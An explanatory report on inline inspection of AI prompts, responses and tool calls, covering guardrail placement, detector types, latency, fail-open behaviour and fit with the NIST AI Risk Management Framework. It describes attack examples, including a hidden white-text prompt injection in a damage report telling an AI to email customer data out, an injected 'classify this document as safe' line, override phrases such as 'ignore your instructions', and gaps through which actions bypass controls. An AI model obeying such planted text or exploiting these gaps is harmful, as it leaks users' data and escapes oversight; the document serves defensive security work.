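# Inspecting AI prompts and responses at runtime, and how it fits the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

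## What inline inspection is and what the NIST framework is

Inline inspection is a security measure for software that runs on AI models. A checkpoint between a model's users, the model and the tools it can operate reads each message, classifies it, and then lets it through, alters it or stops it. The checkpoint usually keeps a record whatever the outcome. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST did not write the framework around this kind of checkpoint, so an organisation that follows it has to work out where inspection fits.

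### One request, from prompt to response

For example, an online electronics shop might have an AI support assistant on its website. A customer writes that her tablet arrived with a cracked screen, attaches the courier's damage report, and asks for a refund. Her message is the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model.

The application always adds other text to that message before sending it to the model. The shop's developers have written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application puts before every conversation. These instructions tell the model to be polite, discuss only this shop's products and never promise a refund above $500. The application also searches the shop's files, finds the page on returns and adds it to the input. Text fetched this way is called a retrieved document. The application includes the damage report too, and the model receives everything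 as one long run of text.

To find the order, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run a function, written in a format the application can read. The application, which is ordinary software, runs the function and passes the result back to the model as more text. A second tool call might issue the refund. The model then writes its response, and the application shows it to the customer.

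A checkpoint could inspect this traffic at almost any step. It could inspect the customer's message before the model receives it, and the damage report and returns page as the application adds them. It could inspect each tool call before the application runs it, and the result that comes back. For the refund, checking the tool call is the last chance to stop the payment. The checkpoint could also inspect the finished response before the customer sees it, in case it contains another customer's address. Each inspection produces a verdict, usually a category and a score.

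Inline inspection holds each message until the check is complete. An organisation can instead use out-of-band monitoring, which analyses copies of the traffic afterwards. This adds no delay but cannot block messages.

Some of what a checkpoint looks for is accidental, such as an employee pasting a password into a chat window. Much of the rest is attack, and two kinds of attack have names of their own. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to make a model produce what its policy forbids. The customer might tell the assistant that it is an actor playing an employee who has no refund limit. In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions sit inside content that the model processes, and they redirect it from its intended task. Suppose somebody has added a line to the damage report, in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the file to email the customer's order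 history to an outside address. The customer may know nothing about it. The attack can work because the model has no dependable way to tell which parts of its input are orders and which are only material to read. (Usage varies, and some security writers count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection.)

A guardrail is any rule, filter or model that an organisation puts around an AI model to enforce a policy on its inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails don't read text, such as a hard limit of $500 in refund software. Inline inspection covers the guardrails that work by reading and classifying text.

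### Preventing and detecting

In security, a control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a lock on the server room or a rule that two people must approve large payments. A preventive control stops a harmful event from happening, while a detective control lets someone find out that one has happened or is under way. For example, a lock on a shop's till helps prevent theft, and a camera above the till helps detect it.

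Inline inspection can prevent an action or only detect it, depending on how the organisation sets it up. The checkpoint can block the refund call, or it can let the call through and alert an analyst. Out-of-band monitoring can only detect, because it sits outside the call's path.

The choice between blocking and alerting matters because their mistakes have different consequences. A blocking checkpoint that makes a mistake immediately turns away a customer with a broken tablet. A false alarm from an alerting checkpoint takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a correct alert may come after the money is gone.

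### Recall and false positive rate

Any detector makes two kinds of mistake, and each has its own measure. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 prompts in a day. People later read all of them and judge that 20 broke the shop's policy and 980 were harmless. The detector's flags came out like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts | 49 | 931 | 980 |

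Recall is the share of violating items that the detector flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Medical researchers call this sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, here 95%.

Recall and the false positive rate need to be read together, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% but also blocks every legitimate customer. The two rates also have different denominators, so in the example, 90% recall amounts to 18 prompts and a 5% false positive rate amounts to 49.

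Both rates also depend on which prompts the readers judged to be violations. If they had applied a stricter policy, the same flags would have produced different rates.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Its publication record credits a single author, Elham Tabassi, but more than 240 organisations contributed to the public drafting process over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview.

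NIST describes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as voluntary and intends it for any sector and any use of AI. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, so each organisation decides how much to accept, within the laws and industry rules that already apply.

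NIST sorts the work into four functions. Govern concerns the organisation as a whole more than any one system. The shop would write down who is responsible for the assistant, train those people, keep an inventory of its AI systems and plan for a failure at the company that supplies its model. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST treats Govern as part of the other three functions, so the work is ongoing.

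In Map, the shop establishes the assistant's context by recording what it is for, who will use it, which components come from other companies and what damage its errors could do. It also estimates how likely and how large each benefit and harm might be. By the end, the shop should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build or deploy the assistant.

Under Measure, the shop tests the assistant before release and regularly while it is in use, and documents any risk that the shop will not or cannot measure. Tests often reveal tradeoffs. For instance, logging every conversation helps accountability but hurts privacy. For such cases, NIST suggests recalibrating the system, reducing its impact or withdrawing it, and also mentions "compensating, detective, deterrent, directive, and recovery controls". That list omits preventive controls, which probably means little, since NIST writes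 about preventing risks elsewhere in the document.

Manage covers what the organisation does with the results. The organisation ranks the risks, then mitigates, transfers (by buying insurance, say), avoids or accepts each one. It also needs a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and a routine for recovering from incidents and telling the people affected. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then move to Map and on to Measure or Manage, returning to each as circumstances change.

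The functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories, each a single numbered outcome. Under MEASURE 2.4, for example, an organisation monitors how an AI system and its components work and behave in production. A checkpoint that reads every prompt or a weekly review of a sample of conversations could help achieve this, because NIST specifies the outcome but not the method. NIST also states that the framework is not a checklist and that an organisation may choose only the subcategories it needs.

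A profile applies the framework to a particular setting. An organisation can write its own, describing how it manages AI risk now and how it would like to, and then work on closing the gap between the two. NIST also writes profiles for wider use. It released one for generative AI, which produces text or images, in July 2024. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

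Two other NIST publications are easy to confuse with the AI RMF. The Cybersecurity Framework covers cybersecurity risk across an organisation, whatever technology it uses, while the AI RMF also covers harms that involve no attacker, such as an unfair decision. Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of specific security and privacy controls for organisations to choose from. The AI RMF instead lists outcomes and lets organisations decide which controls to use.

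It is not yet clear how well the framework works. When NIST released version 1.0, it planned to evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, including whether it measurably improves the trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST also encouraged users to check whether the framework had helped them.

NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would affect at least the Govern function, which has a category on workforce diversity in version 1.0, so subcategory numbers could change in the next edition.

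### From "AI" to "SI" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

The technology is the same. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that SI keeps federal law's existing definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet human-defined objectives. The shop's support assistant therefore counts as SI in federal usage. This is confusing because "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes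 confusion among federal agencies*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, uses an even looser definition. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) defines SI as the technologies in the old definition together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and it is hard to see how an examiner would apply the quoted part.

The order applies only going forward. Wiley Rein noted that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other documents keep their wording unless somebody separately amends them. Giella found both terms on several departments' websites, and reported that California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

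NIST began switching to the new term at once. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) now has the term as its heading, after an edit on 30 September 2026. In November, the agency published a report on a workshop held in May, months before the order. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) shows that the report's title nonetheless uses the new term.

The AI RMF does not appear to have a new name. The menu of NIST's topic page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" after the September edit, and version 1.0 can keep its title under the order because it is an earlier document. But the revised edition will be a new document, and NIST may well publish it as an SI framework.

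The definition could change too, because the order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new one for Congress to enact. Until it changes, "SI" in the title of a NIST document refers to the same systems as "AI" in older titles.

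## Where inspection happens and what it can see

A checkpoint can classify only messages that reach it in a form it can read, so its position matters as much as the quality of its detector. For example, an accurate detector on the shop's website won't detect customer records that an employee pastes into a chatbot on her own phone.

### From capture to record

An inspection has six steps: capture, decode, detect, decide, enforce and record. For example, the customer's message about the cracked tablet would go through these steps, along with the courier's damage report attached as a PDF.

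The checkpoint first captures the message by taking it out of the traffic and holding it. Operators can partly configure how much it captures. Many chat applications resend the whole conversation with every new message, because the model keeps no memory between requests. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, API7's manual page for the AISIX gateway, AISIX reads the entire conversation by default, so one old message containing a leaked password will block every later request in the session. Operators can limit the check to the latest turn, but the gateway still forwards the older messages to the model.

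Next, the checkpoint decodes the message. The PDF arrives as a long string of letters and digits, which the checkpoint has to turn back into text. It may also normalise the text, for instance by replacing lookalike characters with ordinary ones, so that odd spellings don't get past a word filter. Extraction usually exposes the hidden line in the damage report, since white letters come out the same as black ones. Some attachments can't be decoded, for example when a request contains only a link to a file. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, blocks such requests by default when used with the Model Armor scanner.

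One or more detectors then classify the text, using anything from word lists to separate machine-learning models. The checkpoint compares each score with a threshold and combines the results into a decision. In AISIX, any single guardrail can block the message.

To enforce the decision, the checkpoint can stop the message, mask part of it or pass it on with a warning. If AISIX blocks a prompt, the application gets an error and the model never receives the text. Masking is less dependable. Anthropic signs the reasoning its models write, and any edit would invalidate the signature, so AISIX forwards a signed passage unchanged even when a masking rule matches it. API7 advises operators to block such content instead. Finally, the checkpoint records what it found and did.

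### Five places for a checkpoint

| Place | What it can read | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or device | Text as the user types or pastes it, and often the account in use | Unmanaged devices, and programs it does not cover | The employer |
| Network proxy | Web traffic from the organisation's network or devices, if it can decrypt it | Phones on mobile data, and traffic between other companies' servers | The employer's network team |
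| API gateway | Model requests, responses and tool calls that applications send through it | Anything that takes another route | The organisation running the applications |
| Application code | Whatever the application handles, including the user's identity | Every other application | The application's developers |
| Model provider's servers | Requests to that provider's models | Other providers' models, and actions the application takes by itself | The provider, with some settings for customers |

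Encryption is the main obstacle for a network proxy, a server that relays an organisation's web traffic. Browsers encrypt almost everything they send, so the proxy can usually tell which site an employee visits but not what she writes there. To let the proxy read the text, the organisation installs its own certificate on its devices. The proxy can then decrypt each message, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some applications accept only their own vendor's certificate, so they stop working behind such a proxy, and administrators often exempt them from inspection. A browser extension avoids the problem by reading the text before the browser encrypts it, though only in that browser.

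Personal accounts are harder to deal with because an employee may have a private account with the same chatbot her employer pays for. Both accounts use the same web address, so a rule that allows the site allows both. A browser extension or a decrypting proxy can often identify which account she has signed in to, but neither helps if she uses her own phone on a mobile network.

The shop also can't inspect the requests that AI features in a vendor's software send to a model, because those requests never cross the shop's network. Suppose its accounting service adds a button that summarises invoices. The invoices are already on the vendor's servers, which build the prompt and send it to the model. The shop has to rely on the vendor's checks and contract, or switch the feature off.

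For software that the shop builds itself, checks in application code have the most context. The application can look up which customer has signed in and which orders are hers, so it can refuse a refund on somebody else's order. Developers can also place checks at several points. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a Python library that checks the user's prompt, each tool call and its result, and the final output. But the documentation of SCC DigitalHub, a software platform, warns that applications sharing one AI service must each implement the same checks, and that a caller who contacts the service directly bypasses them.

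An API gateway removes the duplication by applying one policy to the model requests that all the organisation's applications send through it. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The organisation can make the gateway hard to bypass by keeping the model provider's access keys only there.

A gateway may not inspect everything that passes through it. AISIX, for example, scans chat messages, along with tool calls and results that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It does not scan files that an application uploads through the separate file route, whatever guardrails the operator has switched on, and the usage log doesn't show that they were skipped. AISIX also relays live audio without checking it.

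Configuration can also leave some requests unchecked. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to one model checks requests addressed to that model but not requests addressed to a group that includes it, even when the gateway passes them to the same model.

The provider's servers receive requests in readable form, whatever device or network they come from. Microsoft offers checks at four points in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents built with Foundry's own agent service. Foundry's guardrails don't cover audio models such as Whisper. If a developer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. The agent's tool calls are then checked for violent content only if its own guardrail includes that check.

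Companies that create models and companies that use them often share responsibility for these controls. Google's *Controls*, a list of security measures for AI, assigns input and output validation to both. It assigns the logging of an agent's actions only to the companies that use models, probably because the agent's tools typically run on their systems.

### What there is to inspect in an agent

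An agent is a model that acts through tools, as the shop's assistant does when it issues a refund. It takes in and produces several kinds of text, and a checkpoint on one kind may miss a problem that is obvious in another.

A checkpoint would look for jailbreaks and pasted secrets in the user's prompt. If it inspected only the prompt, it would miss the instruction hidden in the courier's report, which arrives as an attachment. Similar instructions can be in a retrieved web page or the result of a tool call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes two more entry points. An attacker can write instructions into a tool's name or description, or plant them in the agent's memory, which may persist between sessions. In either case, the user might type nothing suspicious.

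Tool calls show what the agent is about to do. A refund call contains an amount and an order number, so ordinary software can compare the amount with the $500 limit without interpreting language. Classifiers trained on text misjudge some agent actions. The final response is the last chance to catch another customer's address, but any refund has gone through by then.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning could reveal a plan earlier than the tool call does, but a checkpoint may not be able to read it. AISIX used to scan reasoning on three routes, mostly as a side effect of how it processed those messages. API7 has since removed this scanning, so a forbidden term that appears only in the reasoning no longer blocks the response. Some reasoning is also encrypted. If AISIX masks a name in the readable summary, the encrypted copy sent to the provider can still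 contain it.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

Some of an agent's actions don't appear as tool calls. For instance, a coding agent might start a script that opens its own network connection, and a gateway that reads only tool calls would have no record of that connection. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a framework for measuring how much of an agent's activity a control checks.

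The team listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool over the web, a background process, or a scheduled job. It then defined eight arrangements of controls. One has no controls, and the others place them at a gateway, inside the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. For each path under each arrangement, the team worked out whether a control would check the action.

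The team tested these predictions by replaying a fixed script of 15 actions in each arrangement, with no model involved. A separate sensor, Tracee, recorded kernel events, and guardscope compared that record with the control's own log. An action counted as checked if the control evaluated it, as bypassed if it took effect without evaluation, and as prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network block, stopped it. Before each run, the control had to block one forbidden action to show that it was working.

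The main tests used a harness called Pi. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit served as the gateway, Pi's own mechanisms as the controls in the harness, and a program called ActPlane as the kernel control. The team also tried a second gateway, agentgateway. Repeating one gateway test with another harness, OpenClaw, gave identical counts.

| Position of the control | Paths always checked, by analysis (of 15) | Result with the 15 test actions |
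|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | Checked only the web tool calls |
| The same gateway, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1 | Also prevented two direct network connections |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 | Checked both web and local tool calls |
| Inside the harness, with or without a gateway | 5 | Checked all 7 tool calls; the other 8 actions bypassed it |
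| Kernel | 13 | Checked 7 of the 8 other actions; all 7 tool calls bypassed it |

Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gave the operator more detail about each call but did not cover any more paths. By the team's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except the kernel-based one. These include background processes that keep running after the call that started them ends, and files that a tool opens directly.

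The kernel control did much worse in the test than on paper, because it checks an operation only where its developers have attached a hook, a piece of code that runs when that operation occurs. It also has less information. It can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call led to it or what the customer had asked for. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining layers. By their counts, the harness controls and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the team did not run that combination. Most of the existing products they classified sit at the gateway or in the harness, and only one sits in the kernel.

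These numbers measure coverage, meaning whether an action reached the control, and the control may still make the wrong decision about an action it checks. The test script used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. The controls in the test mostly applied rules to actions, whereas inline inspection classifies text. The finding about where a control sits should still apply, since a text classifier also can't judge an action that never reaches it.

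### How much delay a check adds

A check that runs before the model adds its full duration to the wait. If the check takes 200 milliseconds and the model needs 800 milliseconds to start answering, the customer waits a full second. If both start at the same time, the customer waits only for the slower one, so the 200-millisecond check adds no delay. A 1,000-millisecond check started at the same time as the model would add 200 milliseconds.

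LiteLLM offers both arrangements, and in the parallel one it holds back the response until the check has finished. But the model's provider has received the prompt by then, so a parallel check can't keep an employee's password from leaving the company. The company also pays for responses that the check blocks.

Inspection delays add up in an agent. If the shop's assistant makes 20 tool calls in a row, and a checkpoint takes 100 milliseconds to inspect each call and another 100 to inspect each result, the customer waits four seconds longer.

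A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most applications show the text as it arrives. To check a passage before the customer sees it, a checkpoint has to hold it back. The added delay is the number of held tokens divided by the model's speed, plus the duration of the check. For example, holding back 50 tokens at 100 tokens a second adds half a second before the check starts. As long as the checks keep pace with the model, the customer notices the delay mainly at the start of the response.

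Products differ in whether they check text before releasing it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* covers a guardrail toolkit that checks 200 tokens at a time. Holding back each chunk would mean a two-second wait at the same speed, but by default the toolkit sends each chunk to the user before checking it. A customer could therefore read 200 tokens of forbidden text before the toolkit cuts off the response. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the opposite default for Amazon's Bedrock service, which scans each chunk before releasing it. An optional mode releases text first and cannot mask sensitive information. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, about the company's own guardrail library, recommends streaming only for low-risk uses where speed matters, because violating text may appear briefly.

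How long the user waits also depends on how the checks overlap with the writing. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the added delay for an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about 10, with a guard model that needs 36 milliseconds per check. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until the whole response is ready. If the model pauses for a check after every chunk, the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds.

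Yu and colleagues propose having the guard model check one chunk while the main model writes the next. At 160 tokens a second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes in time and only the last one adds delay, again 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, so every check overruns slightly and the total delay is 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from replayed responses. A guard model might respond more slowly in a live service with many users.

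If the application doesn't hold text back during a check, the user may see some of it before the check finishes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the duration of a check by the time the model needs to generate one token. If the ratio is below 1, the check finishes before the next token is generated. Between 1 and 2, about one extra token reaches the user, and higher ratios let through proportionally more. A 36-millisecond check on a model that writes 100 tokens a second has a ratio of 3.6, so roughly three extra tokens would reach the user.

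### Patterns that span two chunks

When a response is checked in chunks, a forbidden phrase can begin in one chunk and end in the next, so that neither chunk contains the whole phrase. NVIDIA's toolkit therefore carries 50 tokens over from each chunk to the next check. This works for short phrases. But *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) points out that no fixed overlap is long enough to catch every match for a rule that looks for an opening word followed by a closing word anywhere later on the same line.

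Frost's program tracks how much of each pattern has matched so far, so it doesn't need to reread earlier text. It checks each chunk before releasing it and withholds the one that would complete a match. Frost proved that, for a restricted set of text patterns, the program blocks at the same point as one that rereads everything from the beginning. The two programs gave the same result in all 101,653 test cases. With 64-character chunks, Frost's program took 30.2 milliseconds to process 16,384 characters, compared with 96.6 milliseconds for rereading, but rereading was faster with 512-character chunks.

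The guarantee covers only fixed patterns, so a paraphrase would go undetected. Withholding the last chunk also can't take back the earlier ones. If a card number is spread over several chunks, the customer may already have most of the digits.

### When the inspector is down

Detectors crash, lose their network connection or take too long. A checkpoint fails open if it then lets messages through without inspection, and fails closed if it blocks them.

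Default timeouts, and what happens after them, vary even within one product. LiteLLM can pass messages to inspection services from several companies. According to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, it blocks a message if the Palo Alto Networks service doesn't respond within 10 seconds. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* gives a default of 30 seconds for a different service, after which the message goes through. If that service hangs, each customer could wait 30 seconds and the message would still go unchecked.

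Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that the filter for its Azure OpenAI service fails open, meaning that requests still complete, unfiltered, when the filter is down or too slow. The application receives the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field. Developers who don't check that field won't know that the filter didn't run.

The shop receives 1,000 prompts a day, of which 20 break its policy. If the inspector is down for an hour, about 42 prompts arrive, so failing closed would block about 41 legitimate prompts to stop, on average, fewer than one violation. This favours failing open, unless an attacker exploits the outage to send many violations. The attacker might even cause the outage, perhaps by flooding the inspector with long prompts. The shop could also treat requests differently, answering product questions but refusing refunds until the inspector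 recovers.

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, had a failure of this kind on 18 November 2025. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, quoted by Willison (2025), explained that a data file for the company's bot-detection classifier doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed. Visitors to customers' websites got error pages, and the disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The classifier looked for bots rather than harmful prompts, but it was in the path of the traffic, as an inline inspector is.

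Cloudflare (2026) has since changed its system to keep using the last working version when such a file is unreadable, an approach it calls failing stale. If none exists, the bot classifier fails open. For other systems, Cloudflare decided case by case whether reduced protection is better than no service. Failing stale also suits prompt inspection when a bad update causes the failure, but it doesn't help if the inspector itself is unreachable.

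### Monitoring outside the path

Out-of-band monitoring, which works on copies of the traffic, avoids most of these drawbacks. If it breaks, customers don't notice. It can use a slower and more thorough model, and it can compare conversations over days. That comparison may reveal someone trying 40 slightly different jailbreaks from several accounts, even if each message looks harmless on its own.

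Monitoring outside the message path can't stop a message, so an organisation can run it alongside inline inspection. Microsoft runs abuse monitoring alongside its Azure OpenAI filter. It recommends that customers combine Foundry's guardrails with Defender for Cloud, which detects attacks, and Purview, which audits prompts and responses. The same detector can sometimes be used for either inline inspection or monitoring. LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail* shows one Purview connection that inspects responses and another that only logs.

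A monitor mode falls between the two. The gateway runs its checks but never stops a message. In AISIX, streamed responses go straight to the customer, and the gateway checks them when they are complete. It records each message it would have blocked. API7 suggests starting a new guardrail in this mode so that an operator can see how often it triggers on real traffic and adjust it before it blocks any customers' messages.

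## How a prompt or response is classified

After a checkpoint captures and decodes a message, a detector classifies the text. Nearly all detectors compute a score s(x) for the text x, and the checkpoint acts when s(x) reaches a threshold t. Suppose the shop sets t at 0.8 for jailbreaks. A message telling the assistant to play an employee with no refund limit might score 0.93, so the checkpoint would act. A complaint about a cracked screen might score 0.04 and go through. Some detectors only check whether a word is on a list, so their score is always 0 or 1.

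Many detectors' scores only rank texts from less to more suspicious. A score of 0.93 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 93% chance of a violation, and the same score can mean different things in two products.

| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and dictionaries | The characters of the text | Searches for fixed words or forms | A match and its position | Misses rewording |
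| Similarity to examples | The text and a store of labelled examples | Compares numerical representations of meaning | Closeness to the nearest examples | Misses requests unlike any example |
| Trained guard model | A prompt, or a prompt with its response | Applies what it learned from labelled examples | A category, often with a probability | Enforces its developer's policy, not the operator's |
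| Language model with a written policy | The text and the policy | Compares the two | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | Slow, and may obey instructions in the text |
| Activation classifier | Numbers from inside the protected model | Often just a weighted sum | A score that can change with every token | Tied to one model and usually one policy |

The first four are listed roughly in order of running cost. An activation classifier can cost almost nothing to run, but it requires access to the model's internals.

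### Patterns and dictionaries

The detectors that need the least computation look for exact words or for patterns such as 16 digits in groups of four. An ordinary processor can run them on a short message in well under a millisecond.

Recognisers for personal data build on such patterns. Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, has separate recognisers for card numbers, email addresses, names and other types of data. To find a card number, it looks for a string of digits of the right form and then tests the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. About one in ten random numbers passes that test, so a long parcel-tracking number will sometimes be mistaken for a card number. Each match has a score, which nearby words such as "card" can raise. Names have no fixed form, so Presidio uses a language-processing model to find them. It reports the type, position and score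 of each match, and a checkpoint can use the position to mask only the card number.

Patterns fail when the wording changes. A filter for "ignore your instructions" misses "forget what you were told", and a customer who spells out her card number in words will probably get past the card recogniser. Patterns also flag harmless text. A ban on the word "kill" would block a question about how to kill a frozen app.

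Patterns can also recognise harmless requests. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that first compares each request with a list of benign patterns and immediately admits any match. It rejects any other request that is flagged by either a pattern rule or Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small attack classifier from Meta. The benign list reduces false alarms, but requests that match it never reach the classifier. If a benign pattern has to match only part of a request, an attacker could get a jailbreak admitted by putting matching text in front of it.

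### Similarity to known examples

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator stores the embeddings of known attacks and compares each new message with them. The score is the similarity to the closest example:

s(x) = the largest value of cos(f(x), f(eᵢ)) over all stored examples eᵢ

Here f(x) is the embedding of x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The embeddings of "Forget what you were told" and "ignore your instructions" can have a high cosine even though the two phrases have no words in common.

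In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) considered this method for Uber's customer-facing agents, using stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests. The method was the fastest of the four designs they compared, but it classified requests least well. It had trouble with requests unlike any stored example, and someone would have had to keep the examples up to date for every agent. Embeddings can also capture a sentence's subject better than its point, so "Refund my order" and "don't refund my order" may have similar embeddings.

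### Trained guard models

A guard model learns from labelled examples during training, so it doesn't need to look them up for each message. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is an early example of a language model adapted for this job. It was based on Llama 2, had seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on 13,997 samples, according to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026).

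Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories and a conversation, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the category. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as s(x). Users can edit the list, but *TRACE* records every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom categories, presumably because Meta trained the models mainly on its own list.

Later guard models mostly used more training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard (2025) on 1.19 million samples and released versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard labels text as Safe, Controversial or Unsafe. An operator can treat Controversial text as a violation (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode).

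Llama Guard is no longer among the more accurate models. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are violations). For harmful responses, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 64.4 and a recall of 52.5%, so it missed almost half of them. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 81.1 in strict mode, and Roblox Guard 1.0, from the games company Roblox, had 81.4.

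Such scores depend heavily on the test. *RealGuard* gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 45 on a dataset called SafeRLHF, while *SingGuard* (2026) gives it 89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which appears to be the same collection. The two papers report almost the same results on another dataset, BeaverTails, so the gap probably comes from the choice of samples or labels. In both papers, Qwen3Guard still scores well above Llama Guard 3 on average. In *SingGuard*, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard also beat GPT-5.1, a much more general OpenAI model from 2025, by 86 to 78.

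*SingGuard* also found that several models that did well on prompts did worse on responses. The purpose of a harmful prompt is often clear, but a response can discuss a dangerous subject at length without giving any real help.

Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma were built around categories that their developers chose, such as violence or self-harm, and none of those categories covers a promise to refund $600. These models also classify conversations, while an agent's risky behaviour may only show up over a series of tool calls. *UniGuard* (2026) therefore also tests AgentDoG, a separate type of guard model that takes the whole series of actions and results as its input.

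### Models that apply a written policy

Newer guard models often let the operator supply the policy as text. The shop could write that the assistant must never promise a refund above $500, and change the limit later by editing one line. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard works this way and comes in two versions, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Mistral's Shieldstral, from 2026, has three billion. *RePolicy* (2026) puts DynaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 in the same group.

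A general language model can do the same job without special training. *Iris Content Guard* (November 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in this role, alongside GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral. They all received the same 14-category policy.

For the general models, the team put the policy in the system prompt and stated the classification task twice, to help each model distinguish its instructions from the conversation it was classifying. This distinction matters because the conversation can contain a prompt injection aimed at the model. For example, the hidden line in the courier's damage report might continue with "classify this document as safe". Repeating the task may help the model ignore such an instruction, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

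A written policy also makes every request longer, and reasoning about it takes time. The general models and GPT-OSS-Safeguard ran at their highest reasoning effort in the main tests, which would probably be too slow for many live chats. The team's own model, Iris Content Guard, receives no policy at runtime because it learned one in training. This keeps the input short, but changing the policy would presumably require retraining.

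### Persona Guardrail's four designs

Uber wanted each of its agents to stay within its job, so that a ride-booking assistant wouldn't give medical advice, for example. The company describes what each agent should and shouldn't do, and a filter checks both the user's message and the agent's final response against that description. Pal and colleagues considered four designs for the filter:

| Design | How it works | Classification | Works across agents | Effort to run |
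|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Compares the message with stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned model | Uses a model trained on examples for particular agents | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | Uses embeddings for clear cases and a language model for the rest | High | High | High |
| Language model | Judges the message against the written description | High | High | Low |

These ratings are the team's own and come without accuracy figures for each design, so the table is more useful for understanding Uber's choice than for measuring the differences. The fine-tuned model did well on agents from its training data but did worse on new agents or after an agent's job changed. Uber chose the language model because it needs only a new description for each agent.

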